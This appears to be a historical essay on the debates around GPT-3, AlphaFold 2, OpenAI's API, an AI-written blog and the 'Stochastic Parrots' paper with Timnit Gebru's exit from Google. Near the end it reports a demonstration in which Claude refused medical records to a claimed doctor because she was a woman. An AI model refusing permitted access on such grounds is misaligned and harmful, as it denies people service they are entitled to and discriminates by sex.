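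However, passing an old test is weaker evidence than failing it was, because the prompts and explanations of the right answers have been public since 2020. The 2022 post *Is Open AI cooking the books on GPT-3* is about similar questions that the writer Gary Smith had put to GPT-3, including one that began "Is it safe to walk downstairs". The doubt in its title applies to any published test, since a developer can train the next model on the questions.

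Problems without a published answer make better evidence. In 2026, AI systems produced new proofs, which they could not have cut and pasted, so that part of Marcus and Davis's description does not fit current models. Their point about reliability holds up better, because users still have to find out when a model that is usually right is wrong.

### AlphaFold 2

Protein scientists had a test that people in the field had accepted beforehand, which the argument about GPT-3 lacked. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and its function depends largely on that shape. Finding the shape in a laboratory can take years. Every two years since 1994, teams in a contest called CASP have tried to predict unpublished shapes that experimenters have only just found or are still working out. The main score runs from 0 to 100 and is roughly the percentage of the chain that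 is in the right place. A score of 90 is informally considered about as good as an experiment.

The organisers released the results of the fourteenth contest, CASP14, on 30 November 2020. According to DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaFold* (2020), AlphaFold 2 had a median score of 92.4, and 87.0 on the hardest proteins. MIT Technology Review's *DeepMind’s protein-folding AI has solved a 50-year-old grand challenge of biology* (2020) reported that it was 25 points ahead of the next best team on the hardest proteins, compared with a lead of about six for the first AlphaFold in 2018.

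In *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14* (2020), Mohammed AlQuraishi, a biologist who had built a rival program, wrote that AlphaFold2 had made the best prediction for 88 of 97 targets. He had not expected scores above 90 on most proteins until the late 2020s. He had wondered whether that year's proteins were easy, but the organisers found them harder than those in the previous few contests.

The claim that AlphaFold 2 was accurate to the width of an atom should be treated with some care. DeepMind gave an average error of about 1.6 ångströms (an ångström is a ten-millionth of a millimetre). Oxford Protein Informatics Group's *CASP14*, a doctoral student's report from the conference, gives a mean error of 3.8 ångströms, with only 36% of the predictions under 2 ångströms. The two calculations evidently differ in what they count, but neither casts doubt on AlphaFold 2's lead.

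DeepMind got this result by designing a new network for proteins, not by enlarging a general-purpose program. John Jumper, who led the research, said that the first AlphaFold had used "relatively off-the-shelf" neural networks and that the team "hit a real wall" when it tried to build on them, as Tech Brew (2020) reported.

AlphaFold 2 starts by comparing a protein with its evolutionary relatives. If two amino acids touch, a mutation in one often goes with a mutation in the other, so amino acids that change together are probably close in space. The program uses these clues to draft a structure, uses the draft to select which relatives to compare next, and repeats this many times. Only about 170,000 known structures were available for training, which is few for a neural network. According to the Oxford student, DeepMind therefore built constraints into the design so that the program had less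 to learn from examples.

Training took "a few weeks" on 16 of Google's TPUv3 units, which Google rated at 420 trillion operations a second each. At full speed for three weeks, they would have done about 140 petaflop/s-days of work, or 4% of the computation used to train GPT-3.

AlphaFold 2 only predicts the shapes of proteins, so it was poor evidence that AGI was near. It was much better evidence that a specialised design could beat what general methods had achieved so far.

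Believers in general methods could still find some support in AlphaFold 2. Its network relied on attention, the central mechanism in GPT-3, which lets a program learn which parts of its input matter to each other. Earlier programs had worked from statistical summaries of the related proteins, in a form that people had chosen. Although AlphaFold 2's designers added knowledge elsewhere, they removed this step and had the network learn what to extract from the raw sequences. They trained the whole system together, from sequences to finished shape.

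### What "solved" meant

In a press release quoted in IUCr's *DeepMind and CASP14*, the organisers of CASP announced that "an artificial intelligence (AI) solution to the challenge has been found". They added that AlphaFold 2 had predicted around two-thirds of the proteins about as well as an experiment. John Moult, who co-founded the contest, was more guarded in Scientific American's *DeepMind’s AI Makes Gigantic Leap in Solving Protein Structures*, saying that "in some sense the problem is solved".

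Two days after the announcement, Stephen Curry, a structural biologist, published a blog post titled *No, DeepMind has not solved protein folding* (2020). Russ Altman, a bioengineer, told Stanford HAI that to a mathematician or computer scientist, "solved" means a method works every time, while DeepMind's worked most of the time.

Another objection was that AlphaFold 2 predicts a protein's final shape without explaining how the protein folds into it. Folding@home, a project that simulates the movements of proteins on volunteers' computers, raised this objection in *Protein folding and related problems remain unsolved despite AlphaFold’s advance*. It resembles the sceptics' objection to GPT-3, since in both cases the program predicts well but critics want more than prediction. But AlphaFold's critics could identify the sequence of movements by which the chain folds as exactly what was missing,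 and experimenters could in principle check an account of it.

AlQuraishi listed five different problems that people call protein folding. He thought AlphaFold 2 had solved one of them, predicting the usual shape of a single ordinary protein from its sequence and the sequences of related proteins. Groups of proteins that lock together and proteins with several shapes remained unsolved, but he thought most of that work was now engineering, meaning that experts knew what pieces they needed even if the work would be long. He considered how proteins fold to be still a scientific problem, and he would not guess whether solving it would take five years or a hundred. On this account, AlphaFold 2 had solved the problem the contest set, but headlines saying that protein folding was solved were misleading.

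The predictions were useful even without the explanation. One group had spent about two years trying to work out a bacterial protein's structure from its laboratory data, and finished in hours when it started from AlphaFold 2's prediction. DeepMind opened a public database in 2021 and a year later released predictions for more than 200 million proteins, according to Google DeepMind (2025). In 2024 Jumper and Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, shared the Nobel Prize in Chemistry for the work.

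In a Hacker News thread after the prize, one user still objected that DeepMind had "a probabilistic model, not an analytical solution". Another replied that there might be no workable formula to find, in which case programs that learn from data would be the only option.

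## The case that control and harm mattered more than capability

The believers in scale and the sceptics disagreed about what GPT-3 could do. When OpenAI announced its API on 11 June 2020, many people on Hacker News worried instead about who would control such programs and whom they might hurt. Those worries don't depend on whether GPT-3 understands anything. A program can fill the web with spam without understanding it, and who owns a program will matter even more if it becomes intelligent.

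### Renting a language model

OpenAI had published results from early customers, one of which reported ratings of 80–90% with the API, up from around 60% with its own software. A user called wildermuthn thought this was a big deal, and argued that since only a rich organisation could train a model like GPT-3, letting others pay to use it was "a democratization of technology".

YeGoblynQueenne objected that customers could not choose the model's training data or adapt the model to their needs, and argued that by wildermuthn's standard, Microsoft had democratised operating systems by selling copies of Windows. Someone replied that the comparison was odd, since OpenAI had published papers on GPT-3 and anyone with enough money and knowledge could build another one. YeGoblynQueenne answered that hardly anyone had the money, so everyone else was "stuck with whatever they choose to train and make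 available to you".

Wildermuthn was talking about access and YeGoblynQueenne about control, and each had a point. Someone noted that OpenAI would let customers fine-tune its models on their own data. But fine-tuning starts from what the model has already learned, so a customer who wanted good Greek from a model trained mostly on English would not get it. (By OpenAI's count, about 7% of GPT-3's training text was in other languages.) Another user thought the complaint made no practical difference, because few people had a computer that could run a model that large. Someone replied that some people did have one and still couldn't run the model.

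Since then, developers have released many models with open weights, which anyone can download, run on their own machines and train further. As of late 2026, the best of these are Chinese and some months behind the strongest closed models. A business that dislikes OpenAI's terms can therefore switch to another model, which was much harder in 2020. But hardly any business could train such a model from scratch, so it still depends on what well-funded developers choose to train and give away. YeGoblynQueenne's fear of being stuck with one seller has mostly not come true, but the fear that everyone else would have to follow a few rich companies has proved more accurate.

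Other users accused OpenAI of hypocrisy. In 2019 it had at first held back the largest version of GPT-2 for fear of misuse, and now it was selling a much better model. "Is there no point at which things become too dangerous anymore?" one asked. A reply quoted OpenAI's policy of cutting off customers whose uses caused "physical or mental harm to people", including harassment, deception, radicalisation and spam. One user disliked this too, because OpenAI would have to either monitor all its customers or wait for somebody to report them.

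OpenAI had a reason to treat the two cases differently. A developer can close a customer's account, but it cannot take back a model that people have downloaded. That safeguard depends on the control YeGoblynQueenne complained about. Some critics wanted OpenAI to hand over the model and others wanted it to prevent misuse, and those demands conflict. Open-weight models have since given users their independence but removed the safeguard.

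Both groups could still doubt that OpenAI should be the one to decide. It had started as a non-profit and then taken investment. When a commenter said that investors would put profit first, someone from OpenAI replied that its "capped-profit" company, which limits what investors can earn, had a legal duty to the OpenAI Charter, its statement of purpose. The commenter answered, "Mind changed." Another user asked why anyone should trust a charter when OpenAI kept changing its structure. When someone joked that Altman would force Y Combinator's companies to pretend to use the API, a user who wrote as if they were an insider flatly denied it, and the joker apologised.

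A user called andyljones, apparently the Andy Jones who wrote about an AI overhang a few weeks later, worried about speed. The search company Algolia had reported that the API answered complex questions four times as often as BERT, a Google language model. Jones wrote that if cloud companies saw such models as a product, $10 million for a training run "isn't much in the face of a $100bn gigatech R&D budget". Somebody replied that the money would also hire a good team of engineers. Jones's worry had more in common with Gwern's essay than with the complaints about OpenAI's structure, because Jones assumed that more spending would keep producing more capable models.

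### A blog written by GPT-3

Several people in the API thread expected spam and clickbait to be the easiest uses of GPT-3. One called it "DeepFakes for text". Another, who had used GPT-2 to write poems and tweets, doubted that a language model could already fool people more cheaply than a hired writer could.

The next month Liam Porr, a computer science student at Berkeley, tried something similar on Hacker News itself. He had no access to GPT-3, so a doctoral student ran his prompts for him. Porr wrote a headline and an introduction for each post, let GPT-3 write the rest, picked the best of several versions and published it under the name Adolos with very little editing. His first post, "Feeling unproductive? Maybe you should stop overthinking", reached number one on Hacker News. The blog drew 26,000 visits and about 60 subscribers, and Porr reported that hardly anyone had noticed that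 a machine wrote the posts.

TechTalks' *An AI-written blog highlights bad human judgment on GPT-3* (2020) examined the thread, which had 198 points and 71 comments. A few commenters guessed that GPT-3 was the author, and other users downvoted one of them. Only one of the 22 separate discussions under the post agreed with points it made. Most people wrote about their own trouble getting things done, and some argued about the headline, which Porr had written himself. Many may have voted for the topic and barely read the text.

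It was also unclear how much of the writing was GPT-3's. A later post contained the sentence "Since I've started this blog I've overcome one plateau after another", and TechTalks took this as a sign of human help, reasoning that GPT-3 had no information about where its text would appear. An introduction that mentioned a blog could have supplied that information, but Porr didn't publish enough detail for anyone to repeat what he did.

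OpenAI's own test was better controlled. Readers judged whether a person or GPT-3 had written each short news article, and they were right only 52% of the time. They knew that some of the articles came from a machine, and nobody had hand-picked GPT-3's best attempts. Carelessness alone doesn't explain the result, since readers who saw articles from a deliberately bad model caught them about 86% of the time.

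People identified GPT-3's short articles with only 52% accuracy, even when they were trying to spot them. Porr's blog showed how few resources someone needed to get such text widely read. He was a student with borrowed access, and he produced filler that programmers, many of whom had been reading about GPT-3 for weeks, voted to the top of Hacker News. He had chosen self-help because it needs little logic or fact. Neither test showed that GPT-3 could make readers believe something false, which was the harm people feared most.

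### "Stochastic Parrots"

Timnit Gebru led Google's Ethical AI team with Margaret Mitchell. In the autumn of 2020 she and several colleagues wrote a paper with Emily Bender on whether language models could be too big. It was published as *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021). "Stochastic" means governed by chance, and the paper called a language model a parrot because it strings words together "without any reference to meaning".

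This was Bender's earlier argument about form and meaning, but here it supported a practical warning. People naturally read meaning into fluent text, so they will trust it when they shouldn't. In 2017 Facebook's translation software turned a Palestinian man's "good morning" into "attack them", and the police arrested him. MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020), based on a draft Bender supplied, cited Porr's blog as another case of fluent text that fooled people.

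The paper also objected to the training data. Even a huge collection of web pages overrepresents young people and people in rich countries, who write more of the web than others do, and the methods for collecting and filtering pages narrow it further. A model trained on old text will also lag behind movements such as Black Lives Matter that try to change how people speak. Nobody can read hundreds of gigabytes to find out what is in them, a problem Bender and colleagues called "documentation debt." They recommended that developers collect only as much text as they could document, which, taken literally, would probably have ruled out GPT-3.

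The paper cited an estimate that training one language model had released 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, while an average person is responsible for about 5 tonnes a year. The figure is a poor guide to ordinary training, because it included an automated search through many possible designs. The researchers who made the estimate calculated that training a version of BERT once released about 435 times less. But Bender and colleagues pointed out that running a popular model might use far more energy than training it. They asked whether it was fair for people in the Maldives, which the sea may cover by 2100, to suffer the environmental harm from ever larger English models when nobody was building similar ones in Dhivehi, the language spoken there.

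The last main argument was about wasted effort. The paper granted that large models had improved at many tasks, but argued that this was drawing researchers away from smaller, carefully chosen datasets and from systems that might really understand language. This argument depends on the sceptics being right about understanding, unlike the one about data, since a model that understands its training text perfectly may still learn its prejudices.

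### How Gebru left Google

Google had approved the paper, and the team had submitted it to a conference, when Megan Kacholia, a vice-president at Google Research, called Gebru into a video meeting on 19 November. Kacholia told her to retract the paper or remove the Google authors' names by 27 November, the day after Thanksgiving.

According to Simonite (2021), in *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru*, Kacholia then gave Gebru's manager, Samy Bengio, a document listing the paper's faults, but told him to read it to Gebru and not to send it. By Gebru's account, the document criticized the paper for being too bleak and treating some topics "casually", but included no specific edits. She spent Thanksgiving writing a six-page reply, in which she asked how she could revise the paper. The following Monday, Kacholia wrote back asking her to confirm that she had either withdrawn it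 or removed the names.

On 1 December Gebru sent two emails. In the first, she told Kacholia she would take her name off the paper if Google told her who had reviewed it and how, and set up a more open process for the future. Otherwise she would leave, after taking time to make sure her team could cope. The second went to an internal mailing list for women at Google Brain, the company's main AI laboratory, and their allies. Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* reproduces it in full. Most of the email is about how Google treated women and minorities. She told colleagues to "stop writing your documents because it doesn’t make a difference", meaning documents about diversity, and suggested looking for ways to put pressure on the company from outside.

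Kacholia rejected the deal the next day. She wrote, "The end of your employment should happen faster than your email reflects," because parts of the second email showed behavior she considered wrong for a Google manager. Google cut off Gebru's account, and Gebru announced on Twitter that it had fired her.

Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, gave the company's side in an email to staff on 3 December. He wrote that reviewers needed two weeks but had received the paper a day before its deadline, and that they found it left out newer work on making models more efficient and less biased. He said Gebru had set conditions for staying, including that Google name everyone consulted, and that Google had accepted "her decision to resign".

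Gebru said that her team had told the public relations and policy staff about the paper two months earlier, before writing it. Both statements about timing can be true, because telling staff about a planned paper is different from giving them a finished draft. Dean's complaint about missing research is weaker. According to MIT Technology Review, the draft had 128 references and mentioned efforts to shrink models and measure their bias, though it argued that these efforts had not gone far enough. Google could have asked her to address that disagreement in a revision.

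Gebru had offered to leave Google later, on terms still to be arranged. Google instead ended her employment at once and gave her conduct as the reason, which an employer doesn't need to do when it accepts a resignation. "Fired" is therefore closer to what happened than "resigned", but it leaves out that she had first offered to leave.

An open letter called the decision "unprecedented research censorship". *Backlash against Google grows over firing of prominent Black A.I. researcher* (Kahn, 2020) reported that more than 1,400 people, nearly 600 of them Google employees, had signed it by mid-morning in California on 4 December. About a week after Gebru left, Columbia Journalism Review reported more than 1,200 signatures from Google employees and 1,500 from academics. By 15 December, over 2,600 employees and 4,300 other people had signed, as MIT Technology Review (2020) reported alongside an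 interview with Gebru.

### The argument in December

On Hacker News, the thread about Dean's email was mostly an argument about how to treat employees. A manager who took Google's side argued that companies shouldn't give in to ultimatums, because the employee will probably stay unhappy and everyone else learns that threatening to quit works. Others thought the second email was reason enough to dismiss Gebru. They argued that most companies would fire a manager who told colleagues that their work was pointless and brought up pressure from Congress.

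Google's defenders also explained the secrecy by suggesting that reviewers might have asked for anonymity before criticising Gebru. She had many followers on Twitter and had clashed there that summer with Yann LeCun, Facebook's chief AI scientist. They also argued that readers would take a paper by Google staff as partly Google's own view, so the company could fairly insist that the paper mention attempts to fix the problems.

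On the other side, a former member of Google AI wrote that they had never heard of anyone using the approval process to judge scientific quality, and that their team usually cleared papers only hours before a deadline. A commenter who had been through peer review at several journals and conferences said that authors there receive written comments and can reply and revise, whereas Google had refused to give Gebru even a copy of the criticism. Another asked why Google hadn't told her to add the missing citations if those were the problem. Somebody suggested that the newer research might undermine the paper's conclusions, so that adding a few citations wouldn't be enough, but conceded that nobody could tell without seeing the paper.

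Language models were difficult to discuss at all because the paper wasn't public. One commenter begged the others to leave the politics aside until they could read it. Another divided the dispute into three questions, none of which required an opinion about language models: whether Google had reviewed the research reasonably, whether it was right to end Gebru's employment after the second email, and whether she had resigned. Race and gender came up far more. Some users thought Google would have answered a man differently, while others hoped employers would stop hiring "woke" people. One admitted that most readers, perhaps including themselves, would side with whichever of Gebru and Dean they already liked.

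The argument was about Google's staff, and hardly anyone asked whether the models' benefits outweighed their harms. The API thread had come closer to that question in June. It would therefore be misleading to call the argument a contest between AI ethics and AI capability, although a few commenters did connect the two. Some predicted, for instance, that Google's language researchers would leave for OpenAI or Facebook if Google put its name to a paper that called their work wasteful and racist. It is unclear from the comments whether users flagged the December thread or moderators moved it down the page.

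### After Google

Google fired Mitchell, too, on 19 February 2021. She had used a script to search her work email for notes about incidents she considered discriminatory, and the company accused her of taking confidential documents. "Stochastic Parrots" still came out on 10 March, at a conference on fairness and accountability, as the University of Washington announced. One of the four names on it was "Shmargaret Shmitchell" of "The Aether", evidently a joke about Google's demand. Gebru had titled her six-page reply "Addressing Feedback from the Ether at Google". In the slides for a later talk, *On the dangers of stochastic parrots*, Bender (2022) credited Mitchell by her real name and listed three more collaborators who were not named on the published paper.

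Simonite reported that many AI researchers who read the privately circulated draft found it unremarkable. Google's attempt to suppress it probably did more to make it famous than its contents did. In mid-2026 the Hacker News user thdr submitted an essay titled *The LLM warnings Google fired Timnit Gebru over have all come true* (LLM means large language model), which got 88 points and 79 comments within three hours.

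Many commenters weren't convinced. The user tptacek thought the paper had not held up at all, because its predictions assumed that models did not truly understand text. Another user, simonw, checked three of the essay's examples of biased software and found that they dated from 2018 and 2019 and didn't involve language models. The best case for the paper's warning about bias came from ipython, who had built a demonstration in which Claude, Anthropic's model, was supposed to give medical records only to doctors. When ipython claimed to be "Doctor Alice", the model refused on the grounds that Alice was a woman. Tptacek suspected that the set-up had primed the model by describing a male doctor first, and asked whether ipython had tried it with the sexes reversed.

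This time the commenters did discuss language models, though one still insisted that Gebru had quit. Users had flagged two of the comments.

In her December 2020 interview, Gebru said that AI research needed more independent funding, so that researchers had options besides large companies and the US military's research agency. A year after leaving Google, she founded the Distributed AI Research Institute, which studies the harms of AI and is not part of a technology company.
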